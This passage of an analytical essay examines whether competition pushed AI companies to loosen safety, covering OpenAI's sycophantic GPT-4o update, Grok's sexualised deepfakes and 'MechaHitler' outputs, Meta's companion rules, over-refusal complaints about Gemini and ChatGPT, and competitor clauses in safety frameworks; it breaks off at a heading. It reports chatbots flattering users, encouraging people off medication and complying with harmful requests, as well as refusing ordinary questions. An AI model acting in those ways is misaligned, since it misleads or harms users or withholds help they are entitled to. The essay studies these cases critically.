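On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o and made it excessively flattering. Users posted examples of ChatGPT praising terrible business ideas and encouraging people who said they had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong with the update. It had added a training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, and OpenAI thought the new signal had weakened another that limited flattery. Before the launch, the update did well in automated tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and launched the update because the other results were good. It later called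 this the wrong decision and promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to stop a launch, even when the figures look good.

The New York Times reported in November 2025 that people who used this version in internal trials were more likely to come back the next day. The team responsible for the model's tone objected, but the company gave more weight to those figures. The *First Amended Complaint* quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous".

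OpenAI doesn't mention a rival in its accounts, and no particular competitor's launch seems to have determined the date. Even a company with no competitors would want its users to return every day, especially if it hoped to sell them subscriptions. The episode is therefore good evidence that OpenAI put popularity above its testers' doubts, but not that a competitor made it do so.

Competition could make a chatbot less careful without anyone proposing to weaken a rule. Suppose a company tries several versions of a model and keeps whichever brings the most users back. If flattery brings users back, the company will tend to choose more flattering versions, even if nobody there wants a flattering chatbot. Competition would make this worse if it led managers to care more about the number of returning users.

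The update lasted only a few days. OpenAI then returned to the earlier GPT-4o, which was milder but still warm and flattering enough that users protested when it disappeared in August.

### Code orange and code red

By October 2025, OpenAI was trying to make ChatGPT more careful with people in distress. It estimated that an update to GPT-5 had cut the share of responses that fell short of its standards by 65% in difficult mental-health conversations. Experts who compared answers found 39% fewer undesirable ones from the updated model than from GPT-4o.

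That same month, according to The New York Times, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "code orange" in a message to all employees. Four employees with access to the message said Turley wrote that OpenAI was facing the greatest competitive pressure it ever had and that the new, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. An attached memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

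This is the clearest link in these cases between rivals and how a chatbot treats people. In a message to colleagues, a senior manager connected competitive pressure with users' response to a safer product. But the public knows the message only through employees' descriptions, and a goal of 5% more users isn't an instruction to weaken a safeguard, since OpenAI could try to meet it with faster answers or better image generation.

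The protections for people in crisis are also unlikely to explain much of the problem. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania. ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users, so that is

800,000,000 × 0.0007 = 560,000 people.

If all of those more than half a million people had left, ChatGPT's weekly total would have fallen by less than 0.1%. So if the safer model was unpopular enough to worry Turley, it must have bothered many people who weren't in crisis, perhaps because it was colder in ordinary conversation. In November, OpenAI released GPT-5.1, which it described as warmer and more conversational. A warmer chatbot can still send a suicidal user to a crisis line, so the release could have fixed the coldness without making the model less safe. It could also have brought back some of the dependence that the October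 changes were meant to reduce. The memo doesn't show which happened, and although GPT-5.1 came out a few weeks later, the timing doesn't prove that the memo led to the release.

Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November to excellent reviews. In early December, The Information and The Wall Street Journal reported that Altman had declared a "code red". He told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT and to put off other projects, including advertising and shopping agents. Delaying advertising may even have helped users a little, because ads give a company a reason to prolong conversations.

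Altman's instruction to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", reported by The Wall Street Journal, is more worrying. Those signals include the kind of one-click feedback that had contributed to the flattering update in April. OpenAI believed it had learned how to avoid the worst effects. If OpenAI was wrong, competition with Google would have led it to rely more on a training method that had already gone badly.

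OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, after executives reportedly overruled employees who wanted more time to improve it. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's products, told reporters that the code red had brought more resources to ChatGPT but wasn't the reason the model came out that week. Work on the model had begun months earlier, which partly supports Simo, but OpenAI could still have rushed the final stage. The employees who wanted more time to improve the model also may not have wanted it for safety work. The reports show that Gemini 3 changed what OpenAI's staff worked on and make it plausible that it brought the launch forward, but they don't show that OpenAI dropped a safety test.

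### The under-18 tests of October 2026

A worse result can reveal very little about its cause, as a more recent case shows. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a system card published on 7 October for updates to two versions of GPT-6, reports lower scores than the previous model's on tests for users under 18. The tests assess "safe completions", OpenAI's term for answers that give as much help as is safe instead of simply refusing. A drop suggests that the model itself became more likely to give a teenager an answer that OpenAI's rules forbid.

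Teenagers using ChatGPT may not have noticed a drop as large as the one in the tests. In the card for its August models, OpenAI explains that it runs its safety tests on the model alone, without the filters and other safeguards used in the finished product, so a filter might catch many of the extra bad answers. It also warns that scores vary somewhat from one run to the next, so the drop might be partly noise. The results also went out of date quickly. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a further update to GPT-6 Luna on 29 October, and the company published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November.

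Outside testers had separate reasons for concern. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT for Teens in August, promising stronger protections and alerts to parents about dangerous conversations. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after that launch and rated the product an unacceptable risk for anyone under 18. ChatGPT still refused explicit sexual role-play, but some other protections had become worse. Testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen accounts linked to a parent's account, but received no parental alerts. The institute published its assessment on the same day as OpenAI's card, so its testers almost certainly used earlier models, and their results can't confirm the drop reported in the card.

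There is no public evidence, such as a leaked memo or an employee's account, that a rival caused the lower scores, and the order of events doesn't obviously suggest it either. A deliberate loosening would also have been very badly timed, since OpenAI was already facing many lawsuits over harm to young people. Eight more states sued a week later. The lower scores seem more likely to be a side effect of other training, because improving a model in one respect often makes it worse in another.

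Competition could still have played a part if OpenAI saw the lower scores and launched anyway to keep up with a rival. Showing this would require evidence of what its managers knew and why they went ahead, such as minutes of the launch meeting. But OpenAI had paused work on its most capable models that autumn for safety reasons, so it was at least sometimes willing to accept delays.

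## Do companies relax content rules because a rival has?

Outsiders have a better chance of seeing one company follow another on content rules than on almost any other safety commitment, because a looser rule rarely stays secret, while a company can keep quiet about a test it skipped.

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is close to a test of whether companies relax their content rules because a rival has. xAI advertised looser rules when it announced Grok in November 2023, promising answers to "spicy questions" that most other AI systems rejected. Over the next two years, Grok went further than its rivals on sexual content, pictures of real people and offensive speech.

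### How far Grok went

In August 2024, Grok began making pictures of real politicians, which ChatGPT refused to do at the time. In July 2025, xAI gave paying subscribers animated companions, including Ani, an anime character in a corset who flirted with them. Weeks later, it released an image and video generator with a "spicy" mode. PC Gamer's *You will definitely see some companies go make Japanese anime sex bots* mentions complaints that the mode made it unsettlingly easy to create sexual deepfakes of Taylor Swift and others. A journalist at The Verge got a topless video of Swift without asking for nudity.

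In late December 2025, X, the social network that xAI owns, added a button for editing any posted picture with Grok. Users told Grok to put women into bikinis or transparent clothes, and Grok posted the results in public, often under the woman's own picture. Some of the people in the pictures were children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised pictures in 11 days, or 190 a minute, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

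Governments reacted quickly. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation on 12 January 2026, and California's attorney general ordered xAI to stop on 16 January. The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January.

xAI gave way in stages. On 9 January it limited image-making on X to paying subscribers, and the British government objected that this merely turned an unlawful feature into a premium one. On 14 January, X said it would stop Grok from putting real people into revealing clothes, even for subscribers. Musk still wanted Grok to be able to show topless imaginary adults, as an R-rated film might.

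Reuters reporters then asked Grok to sexualise photographs of themselves and colleagues, often adding that the person hadn't consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 later that month. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama all refused similar requests from the reporters.

None of these rivals had followed Grok in undressing real people in pictures. But the law gave them a strong reason to refuse, so this doesn't show that they are unaffected by competition. In the United States, for example, publishing such a picture without the person's consent had been a federal crime since May 2025, even if it was made with AI.

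xAI's own laxity was probably a response to competition. The Washington Post reported in February 2026 that Musk had pressed staff to make Grok more popular and had championed a measure called "user active seconds". A company with few regular users has less to lose from a scandal and more to gain from attention, much like the weak teams that take the largest risks in some of Armstrong and colleagues' races.

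### ChatGPT's adult mode

Written erotica for adults is legal in many more places, which makes it a fairer test. Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*, notes that OpenAI announced its plans for erotica after xAI had launched its companions, but also that OpenAI was building on rules it had relaxed earlier. The main events were:

- May 2024: OpenAI writes in its first Model Spec that it is exploring whether to let adults have sexual content.
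- February 2025: it revises the Model Spec to allow written erotica in some contexts, and begins to consider a "grown-up mode".
- July 2025: xAI launches Ani.
- August 2025: Sam Altman tells reporters that some companies will make "Japanese anime sex bots" and that OpenAI won't.
- October 2025: Altman announces that verified adults will be able to get erotica from ChatGPT in December.

OpenAI had been considering allowing erotica for more than a year before Grok's companion Ani existed, so Grok can't have given it the idea. Grok could have affected the timing, because Altman went from ruling out sex bots to promising erotica in two months. That wasn't quite a reversal, though. According to Parameter, the adult mode would have allowed explicit text but still banned explicit pictures, audio and video, so it wouldn't have included an animated companion like Ani.

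Altman did not cite a rival as a reason for relaxing ChatGPT's content rules. MediaPost's *OpenAI Moves Into Erotica, Behind Age-Gated ChatGPT* quotes him as saying that OpenAI had made ChatGPT restrictive to protect people with mental health problems. He acknowledged that this made it less enjoyable for many others, and said new tools would let the company relax most of the restrictions safely.

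Nearly 6,000 people had signed a petition to keep GPT-4o, and some had thought of it as a friend or partner. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Nolan that OpenAI seemed to be telling these users it had heard them. She also thought it might be trying to win customers from specialised services such as Replika. If so, competitors did matter, but they were small companies that had sold romantic chatbots for years, and xAI had only recently joined them.

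Money is another explanation. Malwarebytes' *NSFW ChatGPT?* (2025) cites an estimate that people spent $2.7 billion on AI companionship in 2024. *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) contrasts the October announcement with an August podcast in which Altman said OpenAI could do things that would "juice growth or revenue" but conflict with its long-term goals. His example was a sex bot avatar. He made the announcement in the same month as the "code orange" message about competitive pressure, so OpenAI may have been more willing than usual to do such things. No published document connects the announcement to the message.

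Altman's claim about better tools looks doubtful in hindsight, because OpenAI didn't yet have an age check that was good enough. It planned to estimate users' ages from how they used ChatGPT. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that the system mistook minors for adults about 12% of the time, and that ChatGPT had about 100 million users under 18 each week. If that error rate applied to all of them, the number of minors it would treat as adults would be

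100,000,000 × 0.12 = 12 million.

Most of them would probably never ask for erotica, but even 1% would be 120,000 children.

OpenAI first postponed the launch from December to early 2026. In January, executives had a heated meeting with the company's well-being advisers, according to PoweredbyAI's *OpenAI abandons yet another side quest* (2026). The advisers unanimously opposed the plan, and one warned that OpenAI could create a "sexy suicide coach". In early March, OpenAI postponed the launch again to concentrate on more urgent work.

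Later that month OpenAI shelved the adult mode indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report, describes several problems. OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and its engineers found it harder than expected to make them produce it reliably. When they used training data with sexual material, the models also wrote about incest and bestiality, which proved difficult to filter out. Some employees didn't see how the adult mode related to OpenAI's mission, and heise's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode* mentions a person who reportedly left because of it.

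Investors' doubts may have led OpenAI to retreat from its plans for an NSFW chatbot. Some asked why the company would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside", and were more interested in a "super app" that would combine ChatGPT with coding tools for businesses. OpenAI said it wanted to study the long-term effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before making a decision, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026).

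Competition seems to have contributed to OpenAI's decision to pause ChatGPT's adult mode indefinitely. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI pauses ChatGPT erotic mode “indefinitely”* (2026) describes the decision as part of a shift towards core products as Anthropic and Google became stronger rivals. Neither of those companies was winning customers with erotica. A company that is losing business users to a better coding assistant has good reason to move engineers off a sex feature, regardless of what xAI allows.

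The decision also came about two months after the scandal over Grok's pictures. Investors who worried about OpenAI's reputation had just seen a competitor investigated on three continents, and at least some of them probably thought of it. The accounts of the decision don't mention the scandal, though, and OpenAI already faced at least eight lawsuits over users' deaths, which would have been reason enough to be careful.

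In September 2026, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that ChatGPT's adult-content option still had no launch date and that ChatGPT still restricted erotic requests. By then, xAI had been selling a sexualised companion for more than a year. In this case, a rival's looser policy had not led OpenAI to relax its own, even though OpenAI had publicly promised to do so.

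### Microsoft's refusal

Microsoft faced the same competitors and made the opposite announcement. Nine days after Altman's post, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's consumer AI business, was asked about erotica. "That's just not a service we're going to provide," he said, adding that other companies would build it (Rogelberg, 2025, *After Microsoft invested $13 billion into OpenAI, its AI chief is slamming*). He had argued for some time before Altman's announcement that it was dangerous for chatbots to seem like people.

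Microsoft probably had commercial reasons for keeping erotica out of Copilot, in addition to Suleyman's views. Employers and schools pay for most Copilot subscriptions, as Zou found, and they don't want erotica at work. Microsoft also had $13 billion invested in OpenAI, so it could have made some money from an adult ChatGPT while keeping Copilot respectable. Its refusal suggests that a rival's looser rule creates little pressure when the people who pay for a product don't want what the rule allows.

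Some consumers might not want an adult mode either. The investor Mark Cuban warned Altman that parents wouldn't trust ChatGPT's age checks and would push their children towards "every other LLM". The adult mode never launched, so his prediction was never tested. If Cuban was right, OpenAI would have lost users to stricter companies by copying a rival's looser rules.

### Meta's companions

The most direct evidence that a comparison with rivals loosened a content rule comes from Meta. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Meta’s ‘Digital Companions’ Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025), Meta at first kept its chatbots strict to suit an advertising business with users of all ages. When contestants at the 2023 Defcon hacker conference tried to make several companies' chatbots misbehave, Meta's was much less likely to do so than its rivals', but it was also more boring. Afterwards, product managers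 told staff that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was upset that they were being too cautious. Meta then loosened its rules and exempted romantic role-play from its ban on explicit content.

In autumn 2024, Zuckerberg complained again that Meta's chatbots had guardrails that were too strict and weren't enough like human friends. "I missed out on Snapchat and TikTok, I won't miss on this," he said, according to employees. Chief executives pressing for looser rules rarely name rivals. But Snapchat and TikTok were earlier rivals, and he seems to have meant that Meta had been slow to build popular products, not that those companies had looser safety rules.

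Meta's rules were also laxer than those of its largest competitors. In early 2025 it let adults have romantic role-play with bots that described themselves as high-school students. The free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini apparently did not allow this. If Meta was following anyone, it was the small companies whose companion bots would produce sexual pictures and dialogue on demand.

User demand is another explanation. Meta's staff had tried to interest people in using chatbots to plan holidays and do history homework, but companionship, often with romantic overtones, remained the main use. Meta might have noticed this even without competitors, and Zuckerberg might have wanted more of it.

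### What Meta wrote down

In August 2025, Reuters published extracts from Meta's internal rules for its chatbots, the "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the document, which ran to more than 200 pages. The rules for staff and contractors allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces the articles.

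Other passages allowed a chatbot to argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people, or to invent a disease for a living member of the British royal family if the chatbot said the story was untrue. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It said the examples involving children were errors that contradicted its policies, and removed them after Reuters asked about the document. It kept the rules allowing romantic role-play with adults.

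The published extracts don't mention a rival, but they show how far a company's rules can move from what it would defend in public. Letting adults flirt with a chatbot may correct an overly strict rule, but letting children do so plainly erodes a safety commitment. Meta appears to have loosened its rules for both groups while trying to make its chatbot less boring.

Court records have added more detail about Zuckerberg's reasons. New Mexico sued Meta in 2023 over children's safety on its social networks, and in November 2025 it won the right to include chatbot records (Axios, *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits*, 2025). The documents became public in January, and Reuters described them in a report carried by DZRH News (*Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors*, 2026).

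According to a summary of a meeting on 20 February 2024, Zuckerberg wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed", to let adults have "racier" conversations about sex, and to explain this in terms of "choice and non-censorship". According to another message, he wanted to block explicit conversations for at least the younger teenagers and to stop adults from creating underage romantic companions. A month later, an employee wrote that staff had pushed for parental controls but that managers had refused, citing Zuckerberg's decision.

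Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global policy, objected in an email that teenagers might come to use the companions mainly for sexual conversations. He asked whether Meta really wanted its products "to be known for" that, and predicted a backlash.

No one in the quoted messages gives a rival as the reason, which weakens the competitive explanation a little. However, the state chose the messages to prove that Meta had neglected children, not to find out why. The filing contains nothing Zuckerberg wrote himself, and Meta accused the state of cherry-picking.

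Politics can't explain the February 2024 decision very well either. The Decoder's *Meta's leaked chatbot rules align with the company's push* (2025) connects the leaked rules with Meta's efforts to answer complaints about "woke AI", which included hiring a conservative activist. But Meta hired the activist in August 2025, and the meeting took place nine months before Donald Trump won his second election. Politics may help explain why the rules still contained the passages on race in 2025, but it is less likely to explain why Meta's chatbots flirted.

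Meta tightened its rules under pressure from reporters and officials. After The Wall Street Journal shared its test findings with the company, Meta stopped its main chatbot from engaging in sexual role-play with minors' accounts. After the Reuters articles, Senator Josh Hawley (2025), in *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, demanded every draft of the guidelines and the names of the people who approved them. In a letter published by their national association, NAAG (2025), 44 attorneys general warned that such risks weren't confined to Meta. Meta withdrew its companions from teenagers altogether in January 2026.

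A jury in the New Mexico case has since awarded $375 million over the harm that Meta's apps did to young people's mental health, and Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids* reports that a judge later added $567 million. The award covers much more than chatbots, but other companies' lawyers have probably noticed it.

### Pictures of real people

Meta had loosened its other rules a great deal but kept a strict one on naked or topless pictures of Taylor Swift. Under its leaked guidelines, the image generator was to refuse requests for her naked. If a user asked for her topless and covering herself with her hands, it could instead draw her holding an enormous fish. Reuters published these rules in the same month that Grok's "spicy" mode was producing topless videos of her.

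OpenAI loosened its rules on real people, but less than xAI had. Until 2025, ChatGPT refused to draw public figures by name. OpenAI estimated it had turned down more than 250,000 requests for pictures of Trump, Kamala Harris and other leading politicians in the month before the American election of November 2024. In March 2025 it released a new image generator that would draw adult public figures, unless they asked OpenAI to exclude them. The generator could also draw hateful symbols such as swastikas in educational contexts.

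Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, explained the change in an essay that week. She wrote that OpenAI was moving from blanket refusals to a more precise approach aimed at preventing real harm, and that employees of an AI company shouldn't decide what everyone else may create. The old rules, she wrote, had led to misjudged refusals, for example when the model wouldn't make a person in a picture heavier or make someone's eyes look more Asian, which implied that being heavy or Asian was offensive.

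Grok had been drawing politicians for seven months by then, so the timing fits the explanation that OpenAI was responding to a rival. Two other explanations fit at least as well. The election was over, so a fake picture of a candidate could do less damage. OpenAI also had more ways to catch a bad picture, because it could check both the request and the finished image before the user saw it. That made a ban on every picture of a politician less necessary.

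OpenAI went on refusing sexual deepfakes, put tighter limits on pictures of children, and refused to imitate the style of living artists. If it had mainly wanted to match Grok, it would probably have loosened some of these rules too. Grok may still have made the change easier, because seven months of silly pictures of politicians had done less visible damage than many people feared. OpenAI's staff could learn from that without wanting to copy xAI, and the change would then be largely a correction of OpenAI's earlier rules.

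### Political speech and "nanny products"

OpenAI had revised its rules on political and offensive speech a month earlier, in the Model Spec of February 2025. The new version let the model discuss more controversial subjects and barred it from taking a side by leaving out facts. OpenAI also removed some of the warnings ChatGPT attached to messages that might break its policies, after users complained about needless refusals.

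The political explanation is stronger here than for erotica. Trump had taken office three weeks before, and his adviser on AI, David Sacks, had accused ChatGPT of being "woke". Meta had ended its fact-checking programme in the United States in January, and in April it promoted Llama 4 as refusing fewer political questions. When several companies move in the same direction within four months of a change of government, the new government is an obvious possible cause. OpenAI denied that it was trying to please the administration and said it had long believed in giving users more control.

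Musk's role makes it hard to separate competitive pressure from political pressure. He owned the company behind Grok, which was advertised as less censored, and he was also one of the president's closest advisers at the time. If OpenAI worried about looking censorious beside Grok, it may have feared losing the government's goodwill more than losing users. The dates and public statements aren't enough to tell which fear mattered more.

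In July 2025, xAI loosened Grok's rules on offensive speech by telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that it could support. Within days, Grok was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". Musk said it had been too compliant with users, and xAI removed the instruction. No leading competitor announced a similar rule afterwards.

In February 2025, Google co-founder Sergey Brin pressed for looser content rules in a memo to people working on Gemini. PYMNTS's *Google Co-Founder Pushes AI Team to Work 60-Hour Weeks* quotes him as writing that competition had "accelerated immensely" and that "the final race to AGI is afoot". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Brin also complained that Google's products were "overrun with filters and punts of various kinds", a punt being an answer that dodges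 the question. He wrote that Google should trust its users and "can't keep building nanny products".

This is valuable evidence because Brin privately proposed looser filters as part of the response to competition. It is weaker than it looks, though, because he didn't name a competitor whose filters were looser. The Verge also points out that he was writing to a small group of researchers and had no formal role at Google beyond his board seat, although a founder who controls a large share of the votes can expect people to listen.

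Brin also had good reason to call the change a correction. A year earlier, Google had stopped Gemini from making pictures of people after it drew racially diverse Nazi soldiers, a mistake caused by clumsy efforts to avoid bias. Gemini also refused even simple political questions, such as who the president is. Those refusals did nothing for users, and competitors' chatbots would usually answer.

It isn't clear how much Google changed as a result. In March 2025, TechCrunch found that Gemini still declined many political questions that other companies' chatbots answered, so the memo had no immediate effect on that rule. In a technical report that spring, Google said that Gemini 2.5 Flash broke the company's content rules more often than the previous version, with safety scores down 4.1% on text requests and 9.6% on requests that included a picture.

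Google attributed part of the fall to false alarms in its automatic grading, but acknowledged that the model sometimes produced forbidden content when users explicitly asked for it. The new model followed instructions more closely, including instructions it should have refused. Brin might have welcomed this change, but developers want models to follow instructions for ordinary commercial reasons, so Google could have produced the same scores without anyone acting on the memo.

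## Have companies made their safety frameworks depend on rivals?

Several companies have written into their public safety frameworks that competitors' actions may change the companies' own duties. Brin's memo, by contrast, was private and named no laxer rival. The frameworks govern the models beneath consumer products. OpenAI, for example, uses its framework to help decide when to release a new version of ChatGPT and how strongly to guard against it helping someone make a biological weapon.

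Thirteen organisations had published a safety framework by October 2025. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of the thirteen took competitors' models into account when judging the risk from their own: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The idea behind this is marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists. If a rival's chatbot already gives out instructions for a nerve agent, a second chatbot that does so may add little danger.

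### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. It deals only with severe harm, which OpenAI defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does economic damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Each area has two thresholds. A model with "High" capability makes an existing danger significantly worse, for example by helping someone with basic training to make a known biological weapon. A model with "Critical" capability creates a new kind of danger, for example by helping an expert to develop a weapon that nobody has made before. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it releases a High model, and while it is still developing a Critical one.

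In April 2025 OpenAI added a section that applies if another leading developer has a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then lower the safeguards it requires of itself in that area, but only if it

- judges that doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- publicly acknowledges the change
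- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support this.

OpenAI didn't hide the clause. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement for general readers, lists it among the main changes.

The requirement to stay more protective than a rival is a weak limit if the rival is very careless. Suppose OpenAI blocks 99% of dangerous biology requests and a competitor blocks 60%. OpenAI could drop to 65% and still be more protective. Only the condition about overall risk would prevent this, and OpenAI itself decides whether it has met that condition. Its internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leaders accept or reject it, and a board committee oversees them.

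The duty to acknowledge a change publicly is more useful to outsiders, who would no longer have to guess whether a rival had influenced OpenAI. But rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions without the clause. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it considers, among other factors, "the baseline risk from other deployments", including rivals' models and what is publicly known about their safeguards. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major launches, but it has no specific duty to disclose that a competitor's model changed the decision. It could accept a slightly weaker filter partly because of a rival's model without anyone outside the company knowing.

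### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, a few months before OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks of their own. It promised not to train or release models that reached certain capabilities unless it had certain safeguards in place. In practice, this meant Anthropic would pause if its safety work fell behind.

Anthropic's promise always had an exception for rivals, though it was narrow at first. According to Williams and colleagues, the 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent, but only after consulting governments. In October 2024 Anthropic greatly widened the exception, so that it could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of its thresholds, or was about to, without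 equivalent protection. Anthropic argued that the extra risk would be small and said it would press the US government to regulate.

Anthropic also loosened its policy for reasons with no obvious connection to rivals. In May 2025, it began to apply a stricter set of safeguards, called ASL-3, against the theft and misuse of its models. That same month, it dropped the requirement that those safeguards stop theft by sophisticated insiders. It explained that the main biological danger came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, and that few employees would be able to steal a model anyway. The change may be a sensible correction, but it also made the standard easier to meet just as Anthropic had to meet it, which a company might want whether or not it had competitors.

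### What version 3.0 changed

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which dropped the promise to pause whatever competitors did. In a post announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- It often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but that didn't prove they were dangerous, and a long laboratory trial was also inconclusive.
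- Governments had moved slowly, and American politics had turned against regulation.
- The safeguards that future models might need could be impossible for one company to provide. The research organisation RAND had described its highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible".

The post's long explanation never uses the word "pause". The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is more direct about competition. It says that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protection, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic adds that this hasn't happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

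Anthropic's change is the clearest case on record of a company weakening a safety commitment because of its rivals, and it was responding to what they might do later. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race, the leader also lowers its safety because of what its rivals might do. But competition may not have been the decisive reason for Anthropic's change. The company also blamed politics and the difficulty of the work, and a company may prefer to say that its rivals left it no choice.

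Anthropic kept some commitments that don't depend on anyone else, including a promise to maintain or improve its existing ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons. But it now separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it says it can't commit to the industry-wide measures on its own.

Anthropic also added two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals, which Anthropic calls "not hard commitments", and the company grades its own progress towards them. In Risk Reports, due every three to six months, it assesses the danger from its models and explains why it thinks the benefits justify going ahead. Outside experts must review a Risk Report if it covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out important information.

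Appendix A contains the three commitments that depend on competitors. Two apply only to highly capable models, defined as those that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or that coincide with roughly a doubling of the pace of AI progress, likely because AI is doing much of the research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and release as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its significant lead |
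| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and to delay as needed until it does |
| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

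So the appendix can make Anthropic stricter, whereas OpenAI's clause only permits loosening. But it leaves a large gap when companies are close together. If three companies are a few weeks apart and one is careless, Anthropic has no clear lead and its competitors aren't all careful, so nothing in the appendix obliges it to delay. In the race models, companies are most tempted to cut corners in close races like this. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover, but this leaves the decision to its managers at the time.

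The evidence may also be hard to get. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. A company can hardly show that all its rivals have contained catastrophic risk if it can't see their test results.

If Anthropic decides that the risk from the whole industry is high, but goes ahead partly because its own models add little to it, it must publish a Risk Report explaining what it knows about competitors' models and safeguards and how this affected its decision. If the comparison with competitors plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body meant to protect the company's public purpose, must both approve the report. These disclosure rules are stronger than OpenAI's rule for everyday comparisons, although Anthropic can redact the published version.

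Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February. In April it made clear that it might pause even when Appendix A doesn't require it. In July it narrowed the definition of a highly capable model. A model doesn't count if AI makes progress much faster than it would otherwise be, but other factors slow it enough to keep the overall pace constant. Anthropic said it wanted the threshold to capture the start of runaway self-improvement. The change also makes the first two rows of the table apply in fewer situations.

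### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's first framework, in 2024, didn't mention competitors' safeguards. In February 2025 it added a sentence saying that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones. Williams and colleagues found that it had removed the sentence by September but kept a narrower one, which lets it adjust its protection against theft if a model is no more capable than publicly available models with weaker security. The narrower provision is easier to justify, since a thief gains little from stealing a model that is no better than one already available.

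Meta's framework of February 2025 made the threshold itself depend on rivals' models. It classed a model as "critical" only if a catastrophe wouldn't happen without "this particular model". If a rival's model could do the same damage, Meta's might not count as critical, and the company wouldn't need to invoke an exception. Williams and colleagues couldn't tell how Meta applied this in practice. Meta replaced the framework in 2026.

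xAI had published a framework too, but Williams and colleagues didn't include it among the six. Microsoft's and Amazon's references are vaguer. Microsoft considers how much a model adds to existing tools, including models that anyone can download, while Amazon compares its models with "existing tools", which may or may not include rivals' chatbots.

Anthropic widened its exception for rivals in October 2024, four other companies published theirs in February 2025, and OpenAI followed in April. The closeness of these dates suggests that the practice may have spread between companies, though the February dates have a simpler explanation, since companies had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish frameworks by then. OpenAI's staff had read other companies' documents, because its framework credits Anthropic for the idea behind two kinds of internal report and Meta for some of its criteria,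 but it credits nobody for the competitor clause.

### Has anyone used a clause?

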